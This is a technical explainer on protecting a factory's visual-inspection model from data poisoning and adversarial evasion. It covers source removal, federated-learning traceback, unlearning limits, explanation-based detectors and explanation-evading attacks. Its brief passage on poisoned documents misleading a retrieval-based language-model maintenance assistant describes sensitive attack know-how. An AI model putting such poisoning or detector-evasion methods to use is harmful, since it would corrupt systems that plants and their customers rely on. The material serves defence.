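A small simulation in the 2017 paper shows why a suspect source's records should be removed from the evaluation data as well as the training data. The correct boundary between the classes was at 0, and poisoned data from one source moved it to 2.84. Removing that source from only the training data brought the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation data still contained false labels, so the source would have passed the test. When its records were removed from both sets, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

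One compromised source can still hide another. In the follow-up paper, device A moved the boundary and device B added false records between the correct boundary and the new one. Removing A made B's false records count as errors, so accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and A appeared uncompromised. The method could still detect B. The researchers suggest retesting the cleared sources each time the method detects a compromised one, though with eight cameras this could take up to 64 rounds of testing instead of eight.

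In a test with handwritten digits and no trusted data, the method improved the model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. At 25%, it was no better than having no defence. It is therefore worth carefully checking a few hundred images to use as trusted data.

### Choosing the right groups

Grouping by camera fails if the attacker spreads the poison evenly across cameras. Someone with access to the label database could change seven or eight labels from each of the eight cameras. Removing any one camera's data would leave more than 50 of the 60 false labels, so accuracy would hardly change. But if all the changes came from one account, grouping by account would put them in one group. The plant should try groupings that match the ways an attacker could get in, such as accounts, gateways, firmware versions and suppliers, though each extra grouping raises the chance of a false alarm.

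Forged source labels are a more serious problem. An attacker who can label false images "camera 3" might get camera 3's genuine data deleted, or hide a few bad images among thousands of good ones. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the records. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in AI agents, discusses a computer-checked proof that defences based on content or recorded history can't be relied on if attackers can disguise where data came from. When the system first writes the data, it has to bind the data to its origin. On the housing line, the camera's signature does this, whereas a label added later at the training server could already be false.

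The method can also flag a station with clean data because its products are different. Suppose line 6 makes black housings and the other seven make grey ones. If the trusted set contains only grey housings, the model may do slightly better on it without line 6's data, and the method will delete every image of a black housing. The trusted set therefore needs examples from every product and station. Someone should also investigate a flagged source before its data is deleted. For example, two people could independently relabel 100 images from line 6. If their labels agree with the stored ones, the line was probably flagged only because its product is unusual.

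### Plants that share a model but not their data

A company with several plants may have too few defect images at each one. In federated learning, each plant trains a shared model on its own images and sends a central server only its update, the resulting change to the model's weights. The server combines the updates and sends the new model back. *FedTR* (2026) applies this method to visual inspection on manufacturing lines, where defect data are scarce and plants want to keep their images private.

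The server can't check images it never receives, so poisoned data at one plant can affect the model at every plant. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) showed that malicious participants can poison a shared industrial image classifier while it stays fairly accurate overall.

Some defences look for unusual updates during training. *GShield* (2025) learns how similar honest updates normally are and flags updates that don't fit this pattern. It doesn't need a clean dataset or assume that all participants have similar data.

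If a poisoned model reaches the line anyway, the server may still be able to trace the attack. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, start from one wrong decision, such as a cracked housing that the model called "good". They give each participant *i* a score:

sᵢ = − Σₜ αₜ · ∇L(x, y; wₜ)ᵀ · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Here *x* is the image of the cracked housing, *y* is the wrong answer "good", *wₜ* is the shared model in training round *t*, *gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾* is the participant's update and αₜ is the learning rate. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that makes the wrong answer less likely, so an update in the opposite direction makes it more likely and raises the score.

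An honest plant with few defects can also score highly, because nearly all its images train the model to answer "good". The method therefore calculates a second score for the same answer on an unrelated input, such as random noise. The honest plant pushes the model towards "good" on both inputs, so both scores are high. A malicious plant has a high score on the cracked housing but a much lower one on the noise. The program groups participants with similar pairs of scores and flags the groups that fit the malicious pattern.

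Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets, usually with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The method classified 95% to 100% of participants correctly and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. When it used only the first score, it flagged 10% to 16% of honest participants in 13 of the 15 tests. An older detector that works during training missed every malicious participant in one of the three attacks, on all five datasets.

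Attackers can hide by attacking less often. When malicious participants attacked in each round with 20% probability, the method missed 35% of them, but the attack worked only 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues see this as a dilemma for the attacker. On an inspection line, though, an attack that gets one in five marked, cracked housings accepted could still do a lot of harm.

None of the datasets came from factories, and the smallest test had 40 participants. A company with five plants would have very few scores to group, and its plants might differ more than the simulated participants did.

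The server also has to save updates during training, before anyone knows about an attack. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for tracing poison in federated learning typically depend on such stored information. In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, saving every tenth round took 15 gigabytes, which a plant can easily store. However, stored updates can reveal something about each plant's data, so the partners should agree in advance on who may keep them.

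### Starting from a wrong decision

A plant that keeps all its data in one place can also trace poisoned data back from a returned part. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence estimates to find the training images behind a wrong decision, and needs as few as one affected example. It outperformed five other detection methods in all the researchers' tests. Jia and colleagues found that two earlier tracing methods performed worse when the training data were unbalanced, as inspection data usually are.

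Provenance records can make these estimates more useful. Suppose the program lists the 50 training images that contributed most to the mistake, and the records show that one account labelled 40 of them. If that account labelled 10% of the dataset, we would expect about five by chance. The account may belong to an inspector who handles most of the difficult cases, but the plant now knows whose labels to recheck first.

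Similar tracing works for text. A maintenance assistant built on a language model may look up documents before it answers, and an attacker could add false ones. The method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) identified poisoned texts with more than 97% accuracy across three attacks and three datasets. The plant could then check who uploaded the poisoned texts.

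### Finding every affected model

Once the plant has found a bad source, it can follow the provenance graph forward to see where that source's data went. Suppose the plant learns that camera 2 ran altered firmware throughout March. An engineer could search the graph in these steps:

1. Find every image that camera 2 took with that firmware.
2. Find every dataset that contains any of those images, including validation and trusted sets.
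3. Find every model trained on those datasets, and every model that started from one of those models' weights.
4. Find every image that one of these models labelled, and repeat from step 2 until nothing new appears.
5. Find every line computer that runs, or has run, one of the models.

Step 4 is easy to forget, but it can reveal datasets that contain no pictures from camera 2. The search should also include tamper detectors and alarm thresholds based on the same data. The dates in step 5 show which shipped parts may need another inspection.

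The search finds everything that could be affected, so some of what it finds may be unaffected. For example, a model trained on 10,000 images is probably fine if only three came from camera 2. The plant can start by testing the models now in use on cracked reference parts.

For models it buys, the plant depends on its suppliers' records. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), a law firm's guide for manufacturers, says these records can determine whether a company can trace a corrupted dataset at all, so they are worth asking for in the purchase contract.

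### Removing the poison

Deleting the poisoned images and retraining repairs the model only if the plant finds nearly all of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data and found that retraining after removing 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough to undo the damage. In a set of 10,000 images, that would leave 20 of the 100 poisoned images in place. *Potion* (2024) explains that the remaining poisoned data reintroduces the backdoor into the new model.

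Provenance records let the plant delete everything from the bad source, including poison that nobody has detected. If camera 2 supplied 1,250 of the 10,000 images, the plant loses an eighth of its data and perhaps 25 of its 200 defect images. It can replace some of them with new photographs of its reference parts.

Deleting only part of a source's data can activate poison in the rest. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack in which the attacker adds poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, then asks for the cancelling examples to be deleted. The poison takes effect when the model is retrained or updated to forget the deleted examples. If a supplier asks a plant to withdraw some of the images it supplied, the plant should consider removing all of that supplier's images.

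Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. Unlearning may fail even when every poisoned example is known. When *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on 5,000 known false labels in CIFAR-10, two methods that preserved the model's accuracy left almost all of the false labels' influence in place.

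Unlearning usually works less well when some of the poisoned data has not been identified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods deteriorate quickly when less than 80% of the manipulated data is known. Selective Synaptic Dampening is a partial exception. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a BadNets backdoor with only 10% of the manipulated data identified, though *Potion* describes the method's success as limited.

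The housing line's model takes hours to retrain, so the plant has little reason to rely on unlearning. Retraining is harder in federated learning because every honest plant has to take part again. When Jia and colleagues removed the participants they had flagged and retrained the model, the success rate of one attack fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. Their method had missed 10% of the malicious participants in that test, so some poison probably remained in the new model.

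## Using explanations to detect attacks

If an attacker puts a sticker on a cracked housing, the provenance records show nothing unusual, because the real camera took the picture and signed it. An explanation might still expose the attack by showing that the model accepted the housing because of a mark in one corner.

An explanation gives each part of an input a score, called an attribution. A plant can compare an image's scores with those of normal images, train a detector on the scores, or use them to hide the parts of an image that shouldn't affect the decision.

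### How LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explain one decision

Suppose the inspection model gives the image of a cracked housing a score of 0.8 for "good", and an engineer wants to know why.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the model's outputs. Sofianidis, Rožanec and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing*, describe it as a simple linear model that imitates the complicated one near a single decision. For an image, it works roughly like this:

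1. Divide the image into perhaps 50 patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make 1,000 copies and grey out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the inspection model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The formula is

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₀z₅₀

where *z* is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. If the bottom-left patch has a weight of 0.5, showing that patch raises the "good" score by about 0.5. The engineer should look at that corner.

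SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It reveals the pieces of the input one at a time and records how much each changes the score. Because the change depends on what is already visible, SHAP averages over every order:

φⱼ = average over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is the set of pieces revealed before piece *j*, and *v* is the model's score when only those pieces are visible.

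Suppose the image is divided into two pieces, the bottom-left corner and the rest. The model's score is 0.5 with neither visible, 0.9 with only the corner, 0.8 with both, and 0.2 with only the rest, which would lead the model to reject the housing. The corner adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.5. The rest of the image has a SHAP value of −0.2. The two values add up to 0.3, the full rise in the score from 0.5 to 0.8.

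Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) looks inside the network. The last convolutional layer produces a set of small maps *A*, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each map affects the "good" score, using the average gradient αₖ, and adds the maps together with those weights:

heat map = max( 0, Σₖ αₖAₖ )

The result is quick to compute but coarse. In ResNet-18, an image 224 pixels wide produces maps of only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell represents a square 32 pixels wide. A small sticker and the plastic around it can fall in the same cell. The maximum also discards any evidence against "good", so the map won't show that the crack lowered the housing's score for "good".

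### Comparing an explanation with normal ones

An attack may change an explanation far more than it changes the image. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) attributes this to small pixel changes accumulating as they pass through the network's layers. The plant can therefore record the explanations of normal images and check whether new explanations differ from them.

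A simple measure is the share of positive attribution that lies on the part rather than the background. Suppose the share is normally 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An image with a share of 60% is ten standard deviations below normal, and the plant should pull the pictured housing off the line.

A threshold three standard deviations below the mean would be 81%. If the shares followed a normal distribution, 0.13% of clean images would fall below it, or about 58 a day on the housing line. At four standard deviations, there would be one or two a day. Real shares probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the plant should set the threshold from its own images. If 30,000 clean images, which the line produces in 17 hours, raise no alarm, the plant can be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%.

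This measure misses an attack confined to the part. If the sticker is on the housing's latch, 90% of the attribution may still lie on the housing. The plant could divide the housing into a dozen zones and check whether the attribution is distributed among them in an unusual pattern. A crack also changes this pattern, so the plant should compare accepted housings only with other accepted housings. Even then, an attack that moves the attribution only a little may go undetected. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that compared detectors experimentally, found that detection became much harder when the region Grad-CAM marked in the attacked image was close to the region it marked in the original image.

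Explanations do not help detect an attacker who replaces the image with a stored picture of a good housing. The model classifies that picture using the same features as for any good housing, so the explanation looks normal.

The strongest published results for this approach come from network traffic. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) protected a model that classifies traffic from 105 connected devices as harmless or malicious. They calculated SHAP values for 39 features of each connection and trained an autoencoder on the values from unaltered traffic, so that a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. The table compares their detector's errors per 10,000 inputs with those of a detector that used adversarial training.

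| Error | SHAP detector | Comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM attacks missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD attacks missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool attacks missed | 96 | 3,351 |

The attacks changed the explanations drastically. The time between packets ranked 33rd of the 39 features on clean traffic but second under FGSM.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier but used only standard attacks on it and did not try to keep the SHAP values normal. The autoencoder learned from the explanations of malicious traffic, so the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic might differ. The published SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are also identical for all 39 features, although the two attacks work differently, which suggests a copying error. Even if the false alarm rate of 0.45% is correct, it would mean 194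 false alarms a day on the housing line.

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the model's raw scores and its explanation change. It needs only clean images to set its detection thresholds. The explanation consists of attributions from Integrated Gradients, a method that follows the gradient as a blank image gradually turns into the real one.

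On average, the detector's AUC was 14% higher on CIFAR-10 and 35% higher on ImageNet than those of four other detectors, including feature squeezing and MagNet. Noise disturbed the model's scores more on attacked images than on clean ones for handwritten digits, but less for complex photographs. Inspection images could follow either pattern, so a plant would have to attack some of its own images to find out which.

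An explanation of sensor data may score each reading at every moment separately. On the moulding machine, an engineer would learn less from a hundred small scores for successive pressure readings than from one score for the pressure sensor. Peña, Gómez and Maimó (2025) point out that existing methods don't combine the scores of features that describe the same physical component, and propose a version of Shapley values for time series.

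### Training a detector on explanations

A plant that can generate attacked images can train a detector to recognise their explanations. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on images together with their saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a model's decision. Detectors trained on strong attacks also worked well on weak ones.

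In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP values for the neurons in the network's last hidden layer instead of for the pixels. They reasoned that these neurons represent high-level features, and that the classification of an attacked image relies more heavily on fragile ones. In their CIFAR-10 network, the layer had 64 neurons, so one SHAP value per neuron for each of the ten classes gave every image a "signature" of 640 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to separate the signatures of clean and attacked images.

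The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. The researchers also left one type of attack out of the training data at a time and measured how well the detector recognised it. The AUC barely changed, at 0.965 and 0.973, so the detector could recognise types of attack it hadn't been trained on. They reported high detection rates for most attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, but that rate is far too high for the housing line.

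None of these attacks tried to evade the detector. Fidel and colleagues left that test to future work and noted that it would be difficult because SHAP values have no simple gradient. This offers limited protection, since attackers can approximate the gradient, as they do with JPEG compression.

Perales Gomez, Fernandez Maimo and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks Using Deep Learning and Features Extracted From Interpretability*, used explanations to detect attacks on industrial sensor data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed, and the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard chemical plant simulation. Their main argument is that a separate detector avoids the drawbacks of adversarial training, which lowered the anomaly detector's F1 score from 0.929 to 0.707 on the chemical process and from 0.972 to 0.923 on SWaT. Training a separate detector on explanations took 42.5%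 less time on the chemical process and about 90% less on SWaT. The separate detector ran more slowly than the adversarially trained model but was still fast enough for real-time use.

### Hiding what the model shouldn't need

Explanations can also be used to choose which parts of an image the model receives. Makridis, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2022), in *XAI enhancing cyber defence against adversarial attacks in industrial applications*, tested this on a manufacturing image classification task. They masked images to keep the regions marked as relevant by LIME, saliency maps or Grad-CAM. They then applied gradient-based evasion attacks to the masked images and gave the results to the classifier. Images masked with LIME were the most robust on their dataset.

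One possible reason is that LIME keeps or removes whole patches. A saliency map selects individual pixels where the gradient is steep, which are also the pixels a gradient attack can exploit most.

Masking helps because the attacker can no longer use the hidden pixels. If the model's score changed in proportion to each pixel, an attacker with budget ε could move it by at most

ε · Σ|wᵢ|

where *wᵢ* is the effect of pixel *i* and the sum covers only the visible pixels. A mask that keeps a fifth of the pixels doesn't remove four fifths of the attacker's power, though, because it keeps the most influential ones. If those account for 70% of the total effect, the attacker loses only 30%.

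A bigger problem is that Makridis and colleagues masked the images before attacking them. On the housing line, an attacker would usually alter the part or the image before the plant calculates the mask, so the explanation would describe how the model responds to the altered image. If a sticker makes the model accept a cracked housing, LIME will mark the sticker as relevant, and the mask will keep the sticker and may hide the crack. The study supports using LIME masks against an attacker who acts after masking, but that attacker would need access to the line computer.

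LIME is also too slow to mask every image. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya measured 60 milliseconds per image for their steel-defect classifier. At that speed, classifying 1,000 copies of an image takes a minute, and the line makes 30 housings in that time. Makridis and colleagues therefore proposed an encoder-decoder, which works like an autoencoder but learns to produce the masked image. The plant can then run this network once per image instead of running the classifier 1,000 times.

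The encoder-decoder is another model that an attacker can try to fool. It could also fail on a new kind of defect. If no training image had a crack near the hinge, the network may learn that the hinge is irrelevant and hide it. As with a purifier, tests should include rare and faint defects.

A plant may get much of the benefit without an explanation. Every housing lies in the same position under the camera, so an engineer can draw its outline once and blank out everything else. This fixed mask takes almost no computation to apply, and no attack on the model can move it, but it would leave a sticker on the housing visible.

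*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) applies a related method to radio signals. A detector first checks whether a signal has been attacked. SHAP then identifies the data points that most harm the classification, and the system removes them and fine-tunes the classifier on what remains. The system chooses these points using attacked signals whose correct labels are known and assumes that new signals have suffered the same attack, but a factory would rarely know that much about its attacker.

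### What explanations add to the model's own activations

SHAP can't reveal anything about an image that the model has not already computed. In a network like the one Fidel and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the final layer calculates each class's raw score as a weighted sum of the 64 activations. If SHAP explains that raw score, the value of one neuron for one class is

φ = w · (a − ā)

where *a* is the neuron's activation for this image, *ā* is its average over a set of reference images and *w* is a fixed weight. The 640 numbers in the signature are therefore the 64 activations, shifted and multiplied by constants. If SHAP explains probabilities instead, the formula is more complicated, but the inputs are still the same 64 activations.

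The signature may make an attack easier for a detector to learn. Fidel and colleagues did not train the same detector on the activations alone, which would be needed to measure that advantage. They list two earlier detectors that used activations, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, but these were tested on different attacks. They also list one that uses neither SHAP nor any other explanation. It adds noise to the image and checks the raw class scores, and it caught 99.1% of one type of PGD attack with 0.2% false alarms. Bhusal and colleagues report that other researchers later evaded it with images designed to mimic the expected response to noise.

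Pixel-level explanations depend on every layer of the network, so they can contain information that the last layer's activations lack. A direct comparison is needed to show whether this information helps detect attacks.

Detectors trained directly on sensor readings, without explanations, provide a useful baseline. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues trained such detectors on two datasets, one of electric car charging sessions and one from a testbed that imitates a clean room for making computer chips. CatBoost achieved F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data, and each check took less than a tenth of a millisecond. The attacker built the false readings against a substitute model and didn't target the detector.

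The training data for those detectors included attacked examples. Isolation Forest, which was trained only on unattacked data, scored between 0.33 and 0.42. Sharma and colleagues also used no attacked examples when they trained an autoencoder on SHAP values, yet it detected at least 99% of attacks. Explanations may therefore be most useful to a plant that has no examples of attacks. But the two studies used different data, and neither trained the same detector both with and without explanations.

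### Unstable results

LIME greys out patches at random, so two runs on the same image can give different weights. LIME and Grad-CAM might also disagree about an ordinary housing. An alarm based on a single explanation could therefore be caused by the explanation method rather than an attack.

The plant should build its baseline with the same method and settings that it uses on the line. It can also reduce LIME's random error by making more copies, although halving the error takes four times as many. Sofianidis and colleagues describe DLIME, a version that uses groups of similar training examples instead of random changes, so its explanations are consistent. Grad-CAM has no random step, so it also avoids this error.

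The baseline also applies to only one version of the model. A retrained model may rely on different features, so the plant has to collect new explanations from images it knows are clean before it can trust the alarm.

Tuning can hide a more serious instability. AmI, a detector from 2018, strengthens the neurons that respond to recognisable facial features, weakens the others, and raises an alarm if this changes the face recognition model's answer. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-tested AmI with the original code and data. The original paper reported that AmI caught 85% to 98% of attacks, but Ma and Ye measured only 19% to 66% at the default settings.

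Adjusting one setting reproduced the published figures, but nearly every type of attack needed its own value, and plant operators don't know in advance which attack they will face. The original test also contained only attacked images, so it couldn't reveal false alarms.

Ma and Ye then tried a detector setting that caught every successful attack in a set of 6,705 attacked images. The attack had failed in 5,385 of those images, where the model still recognised the person, but the detector flagged 4,948 (92%) of these as well. Results also varied with the operating system and the machine learning software, so a plant that moves a detector from an engineer's workstation to the line computer should test it again there.

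### Attackers who target the explanation

An attacker who knows about the check can try to change the verdict while keeping the explanation normal. The search from the first section then gains a second term:

max over δ of L( f(x + δ), y ) − λ · ‖ e(x + δ) − e₀ ‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *e* is the explanation, *e₀* is a normal explanation that the attacker wants to imitate, and λ sets the weight given to the imitation. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024), a literature review, concludes that explanation methods still miss various attacks and that attackers can manipulate them to affect users' trust. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten other detectors, which is a further reason to expect that attackers can evade detectors based on explanations.

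Bhusal and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. They report that it remained competitive, and that attacking the prediction and the attributions together required more computation. This is a modest obstacle for someone who can prepare a sticker weeks in advance, but it matters more to an intruder who has to alter each image within two seconds.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) applies to classifiers that make many predictions, each from a random group of features, and take a vote. An attacker who alters a few features can affect only the votes from groups that contain them. To change the result, the attacker has to change enough of those votes, which makes the altered features look important. The method can therefore guarantee that, when an attack changes the result, at least a certain number of the altered features will appear among the most important ones.

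Suppose a machine has 40 sensor readings and each vote uses four of them. If an attacker falsifies two readings, the share of votes that include at least one is

1 − (36 × 35) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.19

The other 81% of the votes stay the same. The attacker can succeed only when the original vote was fairly close, and every vote that changes involves a falsified reading.

The guarantee holds only if the number of altered features stays within a limit, so it covers an attacker who controls a few sensors or a small area of an image, but not PGD, which can change every pixel. The plant would also have to replace its model with a voting classifier.

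There is less evidence on sensor data than on images. Pachl, Langer and colleagues say researchers have not extensively studied the weaknesses of explanations for some kinds of data, including time series.

### What explanations reveal to an attacker

Explanations that help engineers understand a model can also help attackers. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, find out whether a record was in its training data, or reconstruct private inputs.

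A copied model is probably the main danger for the housing line, because an attacker can practise on it. If a model is linear, one gradient map reveals all its weights. In one reviewed study, an attacker needed ten gradient maps to copy a classifier of handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, but 1,000 queries when the classifier returned only labels. Someone who could see the heat maps on the operator's screen might need to send far fewer parts past the camera to copy the model.

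Other explanations leak less information. Oksuz and colleagues found that no type of explanation was dangerous in every case. One attack that used LIME and SHAP worked on several simple models but was ineffective with pixel-level explanations of images.

Turning off the heat maps doesn't stop every attack, because LIME needs only the model's outputs, so an attacker who can query the model can make their own explanations. Adding noise to the explanations helped little in one study, changing the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. The review recommends matching each defence to the way an attacker would get the explanation. A plant can keep the heat maps on the line computer, send only the alarm to other systems, and protect stored maps as carefully as it protects the model.

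*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines explanations from the attacker's side in electricity networks and industrial vision systems. Across these settings, explanations reduced the attacker's uncertainty and helped with evasion, poisoning and copying models. For example, a heat map might show that an inspection model's output depends mostly on the latch, so an attacker would know where to put a sticker.

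Sánchez Collado also points out that companies may adopt explanation tools to meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. Auditors and equipment suppliers may then also see the tools' outputs. The defence tested in the dissertation redistributes importance among features so that the model no longer depends on a few fragile ones. It made intrusion detection considerably more robust with little overhead.

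### Fitting an explanation into two seconds

Exact SHAP values require a score for every combination of visible patches. With 50 patches there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so practical versions must approximate the values. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, which should fit easily within the two seconds available for each housing on the line.

The plant could run Grad-CAM on every image and save LIME for the housings it has pulled off the line. It would then never run LIME on an attacked image whose Grad-CAM map looks normal. The plant can reduce this risk by also running LIME on a random sample of accepted housings. Sampling one in every 100 would mean checking 432 housings a day, which would take about seven hours at a minute each.

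### Whether heat maps help operators

No published study appears to have tested whether operators shown heat maps spot attacks on inspection models better than operators who see only the image and the verdict. The published account of STAR's pilot at IBER-OLEFF doesn't fill this gap.

Heat maps could plausibly help, because an operator who might overlook a small sticker would probably notice a bright spot in an empty corner of the picture. The benefit is less obvious with PGD, which can spread tiny changes over the whole image. The map might then highlight the latch, where a real defect could be, and the operator would have no reason to suspect an attack.

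A normal-looking map could also do harm, because an operator who has doubts about a housing may accept it after seeing that the map highlights the right place. An attacker wants a manipulated explanation to have this effect.

A useful trial would give two groups of inspectors the same mixture of good, defective and attacked housings, and show the heat maps to only one group. If inspectors catch 60% of attacks without the maps, the trial would need roughly 150 judgements of attacked images in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement to 75%. The trial should also measure how many good housings each group rejects and how long each decision takes. Some attacked images should have normal heat maps, because these are most likely to mislead the inspectors who see the maps.

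## Combining the evidence and responding on the line

A strange heat map, a low pressure reading and a failed signature check can all concern the same housing. None of them proves an attack, and the line has about two seconds to route the housing. The plant must therefore decide in advance how much weight to give each signal and what to do at each level of suspicion.

### How STAR connected its modules

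STAR's designers planned a chain of modules to collect signals, assess them and recommend a response. Soldatos and Kyriazis' book described the chain in 2021, and a fuller version followed in 2024. On the housing line, it would work roughly like this:

1. Probes, which are small monitoring programs, collect images and readings, along with details of their source and format. They send these over a data bus, a shared channel from which other modules take what they need.
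2. The provenance service records descriptions of the data in STAR's ledger, which the other modules can consult.
3. A cyber-defence strategy looks for a particular kind of attack, such as evasion or poisoning. Each strategy is a template that the plant adapts to its own line. In the 2024 version, it can draw on the model under protection, the production machines, the provenance records and an explanation module.
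4. The risk assessment engine consults a store of known vulnerabilities and attacks, judges how serious the threat is and proposes a remedy.
5. The security policy manager configures the other modules. The plant's security staff write policies that specify which probes to run, how to set them up and which strategies to use.

The risk engine can also propose new settings for a probe at the start of the chain. After one suspicious image, for example, the plant might record cavity pressure more often.

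*Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) describes a repository that links specific attacks and vulnerabilities to defences, so staff can look up a response during an incident. *H2020 STAR* (Soldatos, 2023) presents a risk engine called OLISTIC, which represents the plant as a graph. Such a graph could show, for example, that the camera and the pressure sensor depend on the same gateway. The paper also presents a policy manager that checks incoming data against users' rules in real time.

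These descriptions show which module passes information to which, but they include no formula for weighing one signal against another. The 2024 version also covers only cyberattacks, so a plant would have to add its own checks to guard against physical attacks such as stickers.

### What STAR built and tested

In 2022, Rožanec and colleagues tried parts of the wider architecture on demand forecasting, quality inspection and predicting workers' movements. They implemented the components separately and had not deployed them in production.

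According to the project's final report on CORDIS, partners integrated STAR's technologies and deployed them in more than eight use cases across the three pilots. But the public account of the pilots on CORDIS doesn't mention detecting an attack. The table compares what the partners built with the test results in the project's public reports and papers.

| Module | What the partners built | Published results against attacks |
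|---|---|---|
| Monitoring probes | A design based on the Elastic Stack, a set of tools for collecting and searching data | None |
| Provenance service | A prototype ledger | None |
| Cyber-defence strategies | Prototypes and a testbed for attacks | Offline experiments, including the Philips image detector |
| Risk assessment engine | A finished version, OLISTIC | None |
| Security policy manager | A finished version using OPA, open-source software for checking rules | None |

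The security modules may well have run during the pilots. That would show that they can operate alongside production, but not how many attacks they catch or how often they raise false alarms. When the project ended, the partners were still developing their prototypes and hoped to launch commercial products within a few years.

KINAITICS, a later EU project, did look at physical attacks. According to CORDIS, a public demonstration in September 2025 showed that they were feasible. The project also produced open-source software to support decisions about AI-driven defence, and methods for analysing risks in systems that combine computers and machinery.

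### Two real alarms and 200 false ones

Suppose the housing line makes 20,000 housings a day. An attacker alters the images of one in 10,000, or two a day. The tamper detector catches 99% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day it raises about two real alarms and 200 false ones, so only 1% of its alarms are real.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more than catching every altered image, which would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. At that rate, the plant would have only 20 false alarms a day, and 9% of its alarms would be real.

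Whether 200 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. If someone picks up the housing and looks at it for 20 seconds, the checks take 67 minutes a day. If each alarm stops the line for five minutes, the stops add up to almost 17 hours, which is longer than the working day.

A simple rule is to act when

probability of attack > cost of acting / cost of missing an attack

If a manual check costs 20 cents and a cracked housing that reaches a customer costs 500 euros, a check is worthwhile when the probability of a crack reaching a customer is above 0.04%. The detector's 1% is well above that. Stopping the line for five minutes means making 150 fewer housings, so the plant would need much stronger evidence to do that, or reason to think many parts were at risk.

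### Combining three signals

The plant can get stronger evidence by combining signals. For each signal it needs a likelihood ratio, the share of attacked parts that produce the signal divided by the share of unattacked parts that do. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Signal | Attacked parts | Unattacked parts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper detector flags the image | 99% | 1% | 99 |
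| Sensor readings contradict the verdict | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Explanation looks unusual | 50% | 10% | 5 |

If the signals are independent, the plant can multiply the ratios:

odds after the signals = odds before × 99 × 50 × 5

Before considering the evidence, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. The three likelihood ratios multiply to 24,750, which raises the odds to about 2.5 to 1, or a 71% probability of attack.

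Requiring all three signals would make alarms more reliable, but the plant would miss more attacks.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per day | Attacks caught per day, out of 2 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper detector alone | 200 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Tamper detector and readings | 2 | 0.99 | 33% |
| All three signals | 0.2 | 0.5 | 71% |

With all three, the plant would have one false alarm every five days but catch only a quarter of the attacks. The plant would do better to calculate the probability of an attack for each housing and base its response on that. For example, a housing at 1% gets a quick look, while for one at 71% an engineer also comes to the line.

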